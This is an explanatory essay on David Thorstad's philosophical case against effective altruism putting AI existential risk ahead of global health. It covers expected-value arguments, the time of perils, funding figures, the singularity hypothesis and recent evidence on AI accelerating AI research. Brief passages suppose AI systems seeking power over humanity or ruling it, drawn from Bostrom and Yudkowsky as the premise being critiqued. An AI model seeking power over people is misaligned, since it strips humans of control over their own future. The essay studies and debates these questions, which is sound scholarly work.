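# David Thorstad and the philosophical case against effective altruism's priority on AI risk

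## Thorstad and the argument he criticises

David Thorstad is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University. He writes about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. He thinks the movement is wrong to put speculative dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of causes such as global health. Effective altruism got its name in 2011 and first became known for promoting health and anti-poverty charities. It was helped by GiveWell, which has evaluated charities since 2007 to find the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. A growing share of the movement's money and attention has since gone to preventing existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics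 podcast, Thorstad described three waves of effective altruism, the first focused on global health, poverty and animals, the second on the far future from about 2020 to 2022, and the third on AI since 2024.

### From Oxford to Reflective Altruism

Thorstad came to the subject through a job at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre with ties to effective altruism. He took the three-year research post in 2020, while universities were withdrawing offers because of the pandemic, and worked there with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. His contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that the best or most important things we can do now are those that most improve the far future. He told Pierson and Gibert that he admires how much effective altruists give away and how hard they pushed philanthropists to ask for evidence. He worried about the movement's turn from well-evidenced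 health work to causes with much less evidence behind them. He moved to Vanderbilt in 2023. In October 2025, he told the host of the podcast Into AI Safety that the purpose of his work on longtermism is to get people to spend more time and money on pressing problems in the world today.

Thorstad makes most of his case in academic papers. "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils" argues that two popular beliefs are in tension: that existential risk is very high, and that lowering it is worth vastly more than other good works. "Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" (2023) criticises the calculations behind the second belief. "Against the singularity hypothesis" concerns self-improving AI, and "The scope of longtermism" argues that longtermism may hold for fewer decisions than its supporters think. He plans to combine these arguments in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*.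 He distrusts critics who claim to have found the one fatal flaw, because establishing a flaw that large usually requires a very strong premise. He prefers to gather many modest objections, each of which a lot of people could accept, and see whether together they are enough.

Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism, began around the end of 2022 as Ineffective Altruism, a name he dropped because readers found it harsher than he intended. In *Blog update* (2023), he explained that its purpose is to use academic research to improve effective altruism from inside and outside. Three of its series are most relevant here. "Academic papers" explains research, including his own. "Exaggerating the risks" examines well-known estimates of existential risk one danger at a time, starting with climate change and then spending three posts on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. "Epistemics",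 named after the movement's word for the habits that shape what a community believes, covers the influence of money, deference to leading figures, and publishing outside academic journals. The last of these frustrates him because people often ask him to answer forum posts and chat threads, and he would prefer that both sides put their arguments through peer review. He does not count himself an effective altruist, though most of his readers do.

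### The argument for putting AI first

The argument Thorstad opposes depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is a thousand lives, so someone who goes by expected value will choose it over a project that is certain to save nine hundred.

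Longtermists combine this rule with a claim about how much of history is still to come. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a demanding version of the view. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future, for them, begins about a century from now. Thorstad criticises this comparative claim, though he has some sympathy with the milder claim that the future matters.

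Applied to AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The future could hold a very large number of lives.
2. AI may cause an existential catastrophe, which would prevent those lives or ruin them.
3. Work done now can lower the chance of that catastrophe.
4. So work on AI risk does more good in expectation than the best proven charities, and should come before them.

Premise 1 relies on enormous estimates of how many people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill put the number at some 100 trillion (10¹⁴) if humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, with ten billion lives in each century. If humanity fills the Milky Way and creates conscious digital minds, the figure is 10⁴⁵. Doubt reduces such totals surprisingly little. Someone who thinks it 50% likely that there will be no future people at all only has to halve the expected number. A credence (the probability a person assigns to a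 claim) of 0.01% in a Milky Way settled by biological humans adds 10³² lives to it.

The argument therefore needs only a weak version of premise 3. Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets against malaria, at about $4,000 per life saved, as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term. At that price, a billion dollars saves 250,000 lives. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a billion dollars spent on AI risk matches bed nets if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 400 million. If only the roughly eight billion people alive today are counted, it has to lower the chance by about one in 32,000. That requirement is much harder to meet but not absurd, and some effective altruists now argue that people don't need to be longtermists to worry about AI.

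The next section, on the value of lowering extinction risk, tests premises 1 and 3. The calculation with 10¹⁴ lives assumes that if humanity avoids an AI disaster, it will live out its whole future, but other dangers (the background risk) may cut that future short unless our age is a passing "time of perils". The third section, on whether AI will improve itself rapidly and seek power over humanity, tests premise 2. The fourth covers the step from the premises to the conclusion, including whether a small probability with weak support should decide where money goes, and other philosophers' doubts about that step.

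### Fourteen cents and five thousand dollars

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* opens with two figures that show how lopsided the comparison can look. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. On those numbers, the asteroid work was more than 35,000 times as cost-effective.

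GiveWell's figure has hardly changed since. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists current estimates of $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for bed nets. These are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024. A net costs only about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived without it. GiveWell expects a larger and more recent grant, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to prevent 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each, based on figures in *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026). The cost per life saved will probably rise, because GiveWell funds the cheapest opportunities first and will soon have much more money to spend.

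The two figures differ in what they count as well as in size. GiveWell (2021) warns that its own estimates are often highly uncertain, but they start from deaths that researchers can count and programmes that they can check against trials. Nearly everyone counted as saved by the asteroid programme is a possible future person, so the 14-cent figure depends on how many people will live in the future. Asteroid risk is also easier to estimate than AI risk, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, while there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Estimating a cost per life for AI safety requires probabilities for premises 2 and 3, which people have to supply largely by judgement.

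### Where the money goes

The largest funder in the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, an increase of over half from the year before. About a third of that went to AI safety. The AI figures below come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical safety research, security and training new people for the field. The health figures cover only the money set aside for GiveWell's recommendations, which is one part of Coefficient Giving's health spending.

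| Year | AI safety | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | about $100 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | about $100 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | $1 billion |

The $100 million is a yearly average. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) records that in October 2023 it promised $300 million over three years, and that it then added $175 million for 2026. GiveWell had not expected the support to last beyond 2025. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving increased the $175 million to $1 billion.

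Thorstad told Into AI Safety that movements such as effective altruism had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from saving lives at $5,000 each. If he means that they cut health spending to pay for AI, these figures do not support the claim. AI funding grew much faster than health funding in 2025, but the commitment to GiveWell's charities did not shrink, and both rose steeply in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports total grants of $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. Governments made the deep cuts to global health funding in these years. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with them.

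There is one sign that health funding was tighter for a time. Coefficient Giving will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, which it describes as a return to its 2022–23 standard. In between, its standard was roughly twice as demanding, so it must have passed over some health programmes that it would once have funded, though this does not show that the money went to AI instead.

The complaint is better understood as an objection about opportunity cost. At $5,500 a life, a billion dollars would save about 180,000 people, if GiveWell could find enough programmes at that price, and money spent on AI safety cannot also fund those programmes. Thorstad makes this point himself when he says that a movement so concerned with doing the most good with each extra dollar sets itself a high bar for moving money from well-evidenced work. The surge in health funding does not answer this objection,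 because the billion spent on AI safety might still do more good elsewhere.

The surge is also unlikely to last. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls it a one-off. The organisation justifies the increase mainly by the large sums it expects other donors and Good Ventures to give in future, which depend on some very volatile assets. A lesser reason is that powerful AI, if it arrives soon and goes well, could make the world so much richer that health charities have less to do, which is a reason to spend the health budget now. So the belief that AI will soon transform the world, which Thorstad thinks effective altruists hold on thin evidence, is part of the reason some extra money has lately gone to bed nets too.

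### What Thorstad grants

A critic could resist the 14-cent figure on moral grounds, arguing that creating happy people adds nothing to the value of the world, that the welfare of future people counts for less than ours, that it is reasonable to avoid long shots, or that repairing past injustice comes first. Thorstad lists objections of this sort in *Three mistakes* and then sets them aside. He assumes a broadly consequentialist approach, on which the value of an act lies in its outcomes, and totalism, on which adding good lives makes the world better. He does so partly out of charity, because these assumptions suit his opponents best, and partly to keep his own argument separate from the other objections. On the blog, he wrote that he accepts or is sympathetic to both views, to maximising expected value, and even to "fanaticism", the willingness to stake a great deal on a tiny chance of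 an enormous gain.

This makes him harder to dismiss than a critic who objects on moral grounds. Suppose such a critic persuades everyone that a future life counts for only a thousandth as much as a present one. The asteroid programme then costs $140 for the equivalent of one present life, which is still far better value than bed nets. A few moral views are strong enough to overcome a gap of that size, and Thorstad allows that the first objection, about creating happy people, may be one of them. Most are not, and longtermists can also reject them without giving up anything they believe. They cannot do that with Thorstad, because he shares their ethics and disputes their sums. If he is right about the sums, the milder moral objections become relevant again, because a discount that makes no difference at 14 cents a life may change the conclusion at $2,000.

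Granting totalism and expected value makes Thorstad's case harder to make. Under those assumptions, a large enough future outweighs present concerns, however odd that may seem, so he has to show that the expected benefits are smaller than longtermists think.

Thorstad's models count only extinction, a simplification that works in his favour and matters more for AI than for asteroids. They leave out a world in which AI permanently ruled over a surviving humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Thorstad gives three reasons for the simplification: many of the estimates he examines also count only extinction, a ruined future holds little value on many views, and including such futures would complicate the mathematics. He invites readers who object to take his conclusions as applying to extinction alone.

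## How much is it worth to lower the risk of extinction?

Thorstad points out that many effective altruists assume a long future when they value work on extinction risk, yet also believe the risk is high enough to make a long future unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad calls this outlook existential risk pessimism and uses a risk of 20% per century as his example. Many pessimists also accept the astronomical value thesis, the claim that lowering existential risk is worth vastly more than other good works. Thorstad argues that pessimism usually undermines this thesis, though it seems natural to expect the opposite.

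Thorstad first set out the argument in a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. The journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the revised version, *High risk, low reward*.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets the value of a given century only if it survives every century up to that point, so the expected value of the future is

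v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is this century's v plus the expected value of later centuries. The cut is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, however high the initial risk.

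A 10% relative reduction in this century's extinction risk shows why. If the risk is 20% per century, the reduction raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and the survivors can expect five centuries' worth of value. If the risk is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but the survivors can expect fifty centuries' worth. The reduction is worth 0.1v in both cases, where v is the value of one century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than v.

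The pessimist's case gets weaker if we compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. A pessimist might think this comparison fairer, on the grounds that halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. But taking one point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05v, a tenth of the value of taking one point off a 2% risk.

None of this makes work on extinction risk poor value, because v is very large. With ten billion lives in each century and a risk of 20%, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives. To match the value of spending on bed nets, a billion dollars would then have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 200,000. The threshold is one in 400 million if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, and one in 32,000 if only people alive today count. Counting future people therefore makes the work about six times as valuable on the Simple Model, compared with more than ten thousand times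 in the longtermist calculation. Thorstad accepts that the work may still be worth doing.

The assumption of constant value looks too gloomy, since later centuries may contain more people or better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, or to its square or cube. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth:

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
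|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

If future centuries grow in value, lowering the risk of extinction is worth more to everyone, but the increase is far larger for optimists, because pessimists expect extinction before most of the growth arrives. Assuming that we can make every future century safer at once doesn't add much value either. At r = 20%, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of v.

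### The time of perils

Pessimists can better defend holding both beliefs by saying that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations rapidly acquiring world-altering technology, after which some learn to control it and pass safely through a "time of perils", while the rest perish. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but, if we survive, will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

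Suppose the peril lasts N centuries, including this one, with risk r in each. After that the risk drops to a lower level, s, and the safe future is worth v(1−s)/s. A cut of f in this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1−r)ᴺ] + fr(1−r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1−s)/s

The first term covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. If the peril lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk of extinction in each, and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, raises that chance to 65.6%. The future after the peril is worth 9,999v, so the extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 160v. The table shows the figures from *High risk, low reward* for the same 10% cut.

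| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The prose of both versions attaches the 160v to a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula agrees with the table.)

A risk of 0.01% per century gives humanity about a million more years on average, the span on which Greaves and MacAskill base their estimate of 10¹⁴ lives. If two centuries of peril come first, the reduction that a billion dollars has to buy is again about one in 320 million. So if risk today is as high as pessimists think, their calculation requires something like the bottom-left figure in the table.

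A short period of peril also reverses the effect of pessimism about the present, so that a higher current risk makes reducing it more valuable. If safety is two centuries away, a 10% cut in risk is worth about eight times as much when the current risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Pessimists can therefore consider reducing risk astronomically valuable, as long as they are extremely optimistic about everything after the next few centuries. Thorstad objects that their reasons for pessimism count against that optimism. They think risk is high because technology has given us new powers of destruction, and future technology will be more powerful still. That makes it hard to see why the risk would fall two-thousandfold, from 20% to 0.01%.

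### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan and Ord think that our power has outgrown our wisdom, and that we will be safer when our wisdom catches up. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk, so he tries to fill in the details. Perfect unity would make governments care about everyone's safety instead of just their own citizens'. But many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply their concern by twenty at most. As for patience, voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. He leaves open the possibility that several virtues together could lower the risk more.

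He has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its income on safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad mainly objects that in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, the danger comes from consumption. That fits climate change, but the risks that worry pessimists most, from AI and engineered pathogens, grow with technology. Spending on safety can also backfire. Ord himself opposes research on deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth. And the model describes what an ideal planner would do, while real countries would each prefer to leave the expense to the others.

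Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that new technology always raises the risk directly. The planner can reduce the risk by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible, such as by banning a dangerous production process. In their example, a strict enough policy can hold risk steady while consumption still grows, because risk responds more strongly to policy than to technology. If the value people place on extra consumption falls quickly enough as they consume more, the best policy lowers risk fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. They believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism. It answers his main objection but not the one about real governments, since the planner may care little about the distant future but still has to regulate the whole world competently.

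Space settlement could protect humanity from some natural risks, since an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with his one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI capable of taking over the Earth. Matthew Rendall replies in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that some settlers would cut off contact to escape dangerous ideas and hostile AI, and that only a minority of colonies would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. That could work for colonies around other stars, but colonies within the solar system would be fragile and within reach of a spacecraft. Settling other stars will take a long time. If it takes 2,000 years and the risk is 20% per century,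 humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving long enough to do it.

### AI as a way out

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the most relevant objection here, that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this idea in a footnote and explains that the question is too big for the paper. In his August 2022 summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, he likewise limits his conclusion to arguments that do not appeal to AI.

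Rendall takes up this gap in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He argues that we face the risk of nuclear war for as long as there are nuclear weapons, but may face the arrival of superintelligence only once. If we survive it, that part of the risk may be gone for good. By itself, this doesn't help the pessimist much. Suppose AI accounts for 19 of this century's 20 percentage points of risk, and the risk afterwards is 1% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 2v, which is twenty times the Simple Model's answer but still not astronomical.

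The value is astronomical only if the other risks fall as well. Rendall suggests that a benign superintelligence might suppress them permanently, and puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why he chose 5%, he said it was his subjective judgement. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that very advanced AI has a nontrivial chance of nearly eliminating extinction risk for billions of years. The fourth section covers whether credences like these are enough.

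This reply adds premises to the case for putting AI first. AI still has to be dangerous and the future large, but superintelligence also has to be possible and arrive before something else kills us, and a benign version has to keep every other risk low, including the risk from rival AI systems, for thousands of centuries. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming, as Thorstad does, have less reason to fear it and no reason to expect it to protect them. But his paper doesn't give people who do expect it a reason to reject the time of perils hypothesis.

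### Period risk and cumulative risk

Thorstad's *Three mistakes*, accepted for publication in *Ethics*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. One comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth at least a hundred million (10⁸) lives.

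Thorstad objects that this confuses the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. With a constant risk r per century, humanity survives all ten million centuries with probability (1−r)^10,000,000. For that probability to reach 10⁻⁸, r can be no higher than about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 540,000, which is about a hundred thousand times lower than the pessimist's 20%. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.) A seemingly small reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in every century, and people alive today cannot control the risk in most of them.

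Suppose Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk applies only to this century, and the risk is a constant 20% per century. Humanity can then expect to last five centuries, with a billion lives in each, so the reduction saves an expected 50 lives rather than Bostrom's hundred million.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that risk may fall to such a low level for reasons other than our actions today, in which case surviving this century gives us a share in the long future that follows. Risk this low has a precedent in nature, since nautiluses have been around for some 500 million years. If this is right, Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about how risk will change over time, which is an empirical question rather than a mathematical one, and "mistake" is too strong a word for assuming that risk will fall. But Thorstad is right that Bostrom's conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumption and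 that readers of the original claim would not notice it.

### Background risk

The next correction is to account for every danger other than the one someone is trying to reduce. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion on biosecurity lowered the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that 10¹⁶ years of human life were at stake, from a population of ten billion surviving for a million years. Their most favourable estimate, which used a 2% chance of catastrophe per century, was 12.5 cents.

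Even if the programme saves humanity from a pandemic, something else may still cause extinction. When Thorstad adds enough background risk to bring the total to 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. That figure is still based on the assumption that the $250 billion makes every future century safer. If it helps only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Less favourable starting estimates lead to much higher costs, with one rising from $18 to about $35,000.

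These results depend heavily on the total level of risk. If it is only 1% per century, and biological threats account for all of it, the same formulas give 25 cents and $25, and biosecurity comes out ahead even if it helps for just one century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's million years is about as long as a typical species lasts, so assuming that risk stays at 20% per century forever may be more contentious than assuming a future of that length. In a footnote, Thorstad raises a problem that is closer to a mathematical error. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the chance of catastrophe and the number of lives at stake separately and then multiplied them, although we should expect fewer future lives in a more dangerous world.

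### How many people are still to come?

Longtermists often estimate the future population from how many people a place could support. Demographers estimate it from how many children people will actually have, and that number has fallen from an average of more than five per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 now. Thorstad relies on projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and the population shrinks for centuries. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even if nothing wiped humanity out. With 30 billion lives at stake, a billion dollars would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 120,000 to match the same spending on bed nets.

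This correction matters more than it first seems, because background risk alone does not make the expected number of future lives small if populations could become very large. One estimate that Thorstad examines puts the capacity of the solar system at 10¹⁹ lives per century. Even at a constant risk of 20% per century, a solar system filled to capacity would have 4 × 10¹⁹ expected future lives. If filling it took a thousand years, the expected number would still be about a tenth of that. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that a civilisation doomed to destroy itself after 10,000 years could still create enormous value first. Thorstad can resist this argument only if people are very unlikely ever to multiply enough to fill the available space.

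Thorstad answers the usual reasons for expecting fertility to recover. Religious and other high-fertility groups might come to dominate the population, but their birth rates are falling too, and children do not reliably copy their parents' family size. Technology might make it easier to raise children, but washing machines, disposable nappies and much shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population in the next century or two, but much weaker grounds for a forecast over the two thousand years that the projection covers. Geruso and Spears tried fertility rates from 1.0 to 1.8 and found few future births in every case, but a rate that stayed above about two would make the population grow. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even if the population has only a 1% chance of expanding to its limits, the expected total falls by a factor of only a hundred.

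Digital minds are the most obvious way to break the trend, since their makers could programme them to value expansion. Thorstad acknowledges this, but points out an awkward consequence, which he leaves readers to judge: people who value large populations of such minds may have reason to protect future digital populations even at the expense of human safety and welfare.

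## Will AI improve itself rapidly and seek power over humanity?

Premise 2 of the argument for putting AI first is that AI may cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known case for this premise comes from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that AI systems may improve themselves so quickly that one of them soon surpasses all of humanity, and that this system may well seek power over us because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad has written a paper against each of these two claims.

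### The singularity hypothesis

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) divides the modern version of this idea into three parts: a quantity, which is the general intelligence of AI systems; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period; and a claim that the growth will continue until it causes a fundamental break in human history and our fate depends on systems far more intelligent than us. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

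Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself rapidly. He grants, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" means something and that machines will soon reach the human level, though other critics deny one or the other. Even exponential growth can be slower than supporters expect. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while Bostrom thinks the rise to superintelligence will very probably take between minutes and a few years.

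Bostrom's model shows what that would require:

growth in intelligence = design effort / difficulty

Difficulty here means the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Suppose AI does its own design work, so that the effort put into it rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence. How fast its intelligence grows then depends on how difficulty changes. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by one unit a year.

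| When intelligence doubles, difficulty | Type of growth | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | linear | 999 years |
| stays the same | exponential | 6.9 years |
| halves | explosive | just under 1 year |

In the last row, the formula gives infinite intelligence after exactly one year. Bostrom makes the same assumption as that row, and in his version intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

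### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that supporters of the hypothesis bear the burden of proof, because growth this fast rarely lasts. World population, for example, grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity in 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off. The hypothesis therefore starts with a low probability, and its supporters need strong evidence for it, not just a demonstration that it is physically possible.

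Ideas also get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and capital as its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, whoever studies it.

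A single bottleneck can limit the speed of the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure can go faster and the rest cannot, the procedure will never run more than ten times as fast. Physical limits make some bottlenecks likely. New chip factories cost billions and take time to build, circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.

Thorstad's last reason is that performance rises more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains.

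This is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on the scale used. A gain of 400 points in a chess rating means ten times better odds against the same opponent, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure of intelligence, and they need one, because without it "orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning either.

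### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers argues that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and produced a computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and we cannot infer from it whether the pattern lasts through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

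Bostrom goes into more detail, suggesting that improving AI might remain easy because AI could absorb more data, run on better hardware or begin as a copy of a human brain that programmers then streamline. Thorstad finds these developments plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

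Bostrom uses history to argue that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He reasons that if AI systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with constant effort, difficulty must have halved with each doubling. Thorstad answers that the doubling was in hardware, not intelligence, and that effort was far from constant. With these corrections, the record suggests that difficulty has been rising. This criticism undermines Bostrom's evidence for the bottom row of the table, but not I. J. Good's reasoning.

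### An explosion in software

Much of Thorstad's evidence concerns chips, but an intelligence explosion might not need better ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue that software improvements alone could plausibly cause one. Once AI can do AI research, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same hardware, and they improve the software again.

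Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. Suppose that each doubling of total research to date produces 1.5 doublings in software, and that the AI workforce grows in step with the software. Each software doubling takes more research than the last, as Thorstad expects, but the workforce grows even faster, so each doubling takes only about 79% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the model predicts an unlimited number of doublings in less than five years. If each doubling of research instead produces only half a doubling in software, each software doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

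Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles, but the workforce compounds over the same cycles. He therefore needs to show that productivity falls faster than the workforce grows, not just that ideas get harder to find.

His point about bottlenecks holds up better. AI researchers still have to run experiments, which need chips, and software can only get so efficient. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) addresses some of this by modelling the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. But both this analysis and Eth and Davidson's rely heavily on estimates from a single 2024 paper by Besiroglu and colleagues. That is limited evidence for a forecast that changes so much depending on whether an estimate falls above or below one threshold.

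### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

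Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

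If the estimate is right, AI is now speeding up research more than rising difficulty is slowing it down, at least at one company and on tasks with clear answers. That is evidence against the expectation that diminishing returns would be slowing progress by now. But a change from one steady speed to a faster one is still linear growth. The singularity hypothesis requires the speed to keep rising, over a far greater range.

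Even if there is a bottleneck, it might not be visible yet. If AI can speed up only nine-tenths of research, making that part 2.25 times as fast doubles the overall pace, but making it 100 times as fast makes the overall pace only about nine times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is good evidence about 2027, but weak evidence about the many rounds of self-improvement after it.

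Other evidence is less favourable to the hypothesis. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

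In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Coming up with research ideas may be a different ability from writing code quickly. If AI improves much more slowly at coming up with ideas, progress will still be limited by how fast people can do it.

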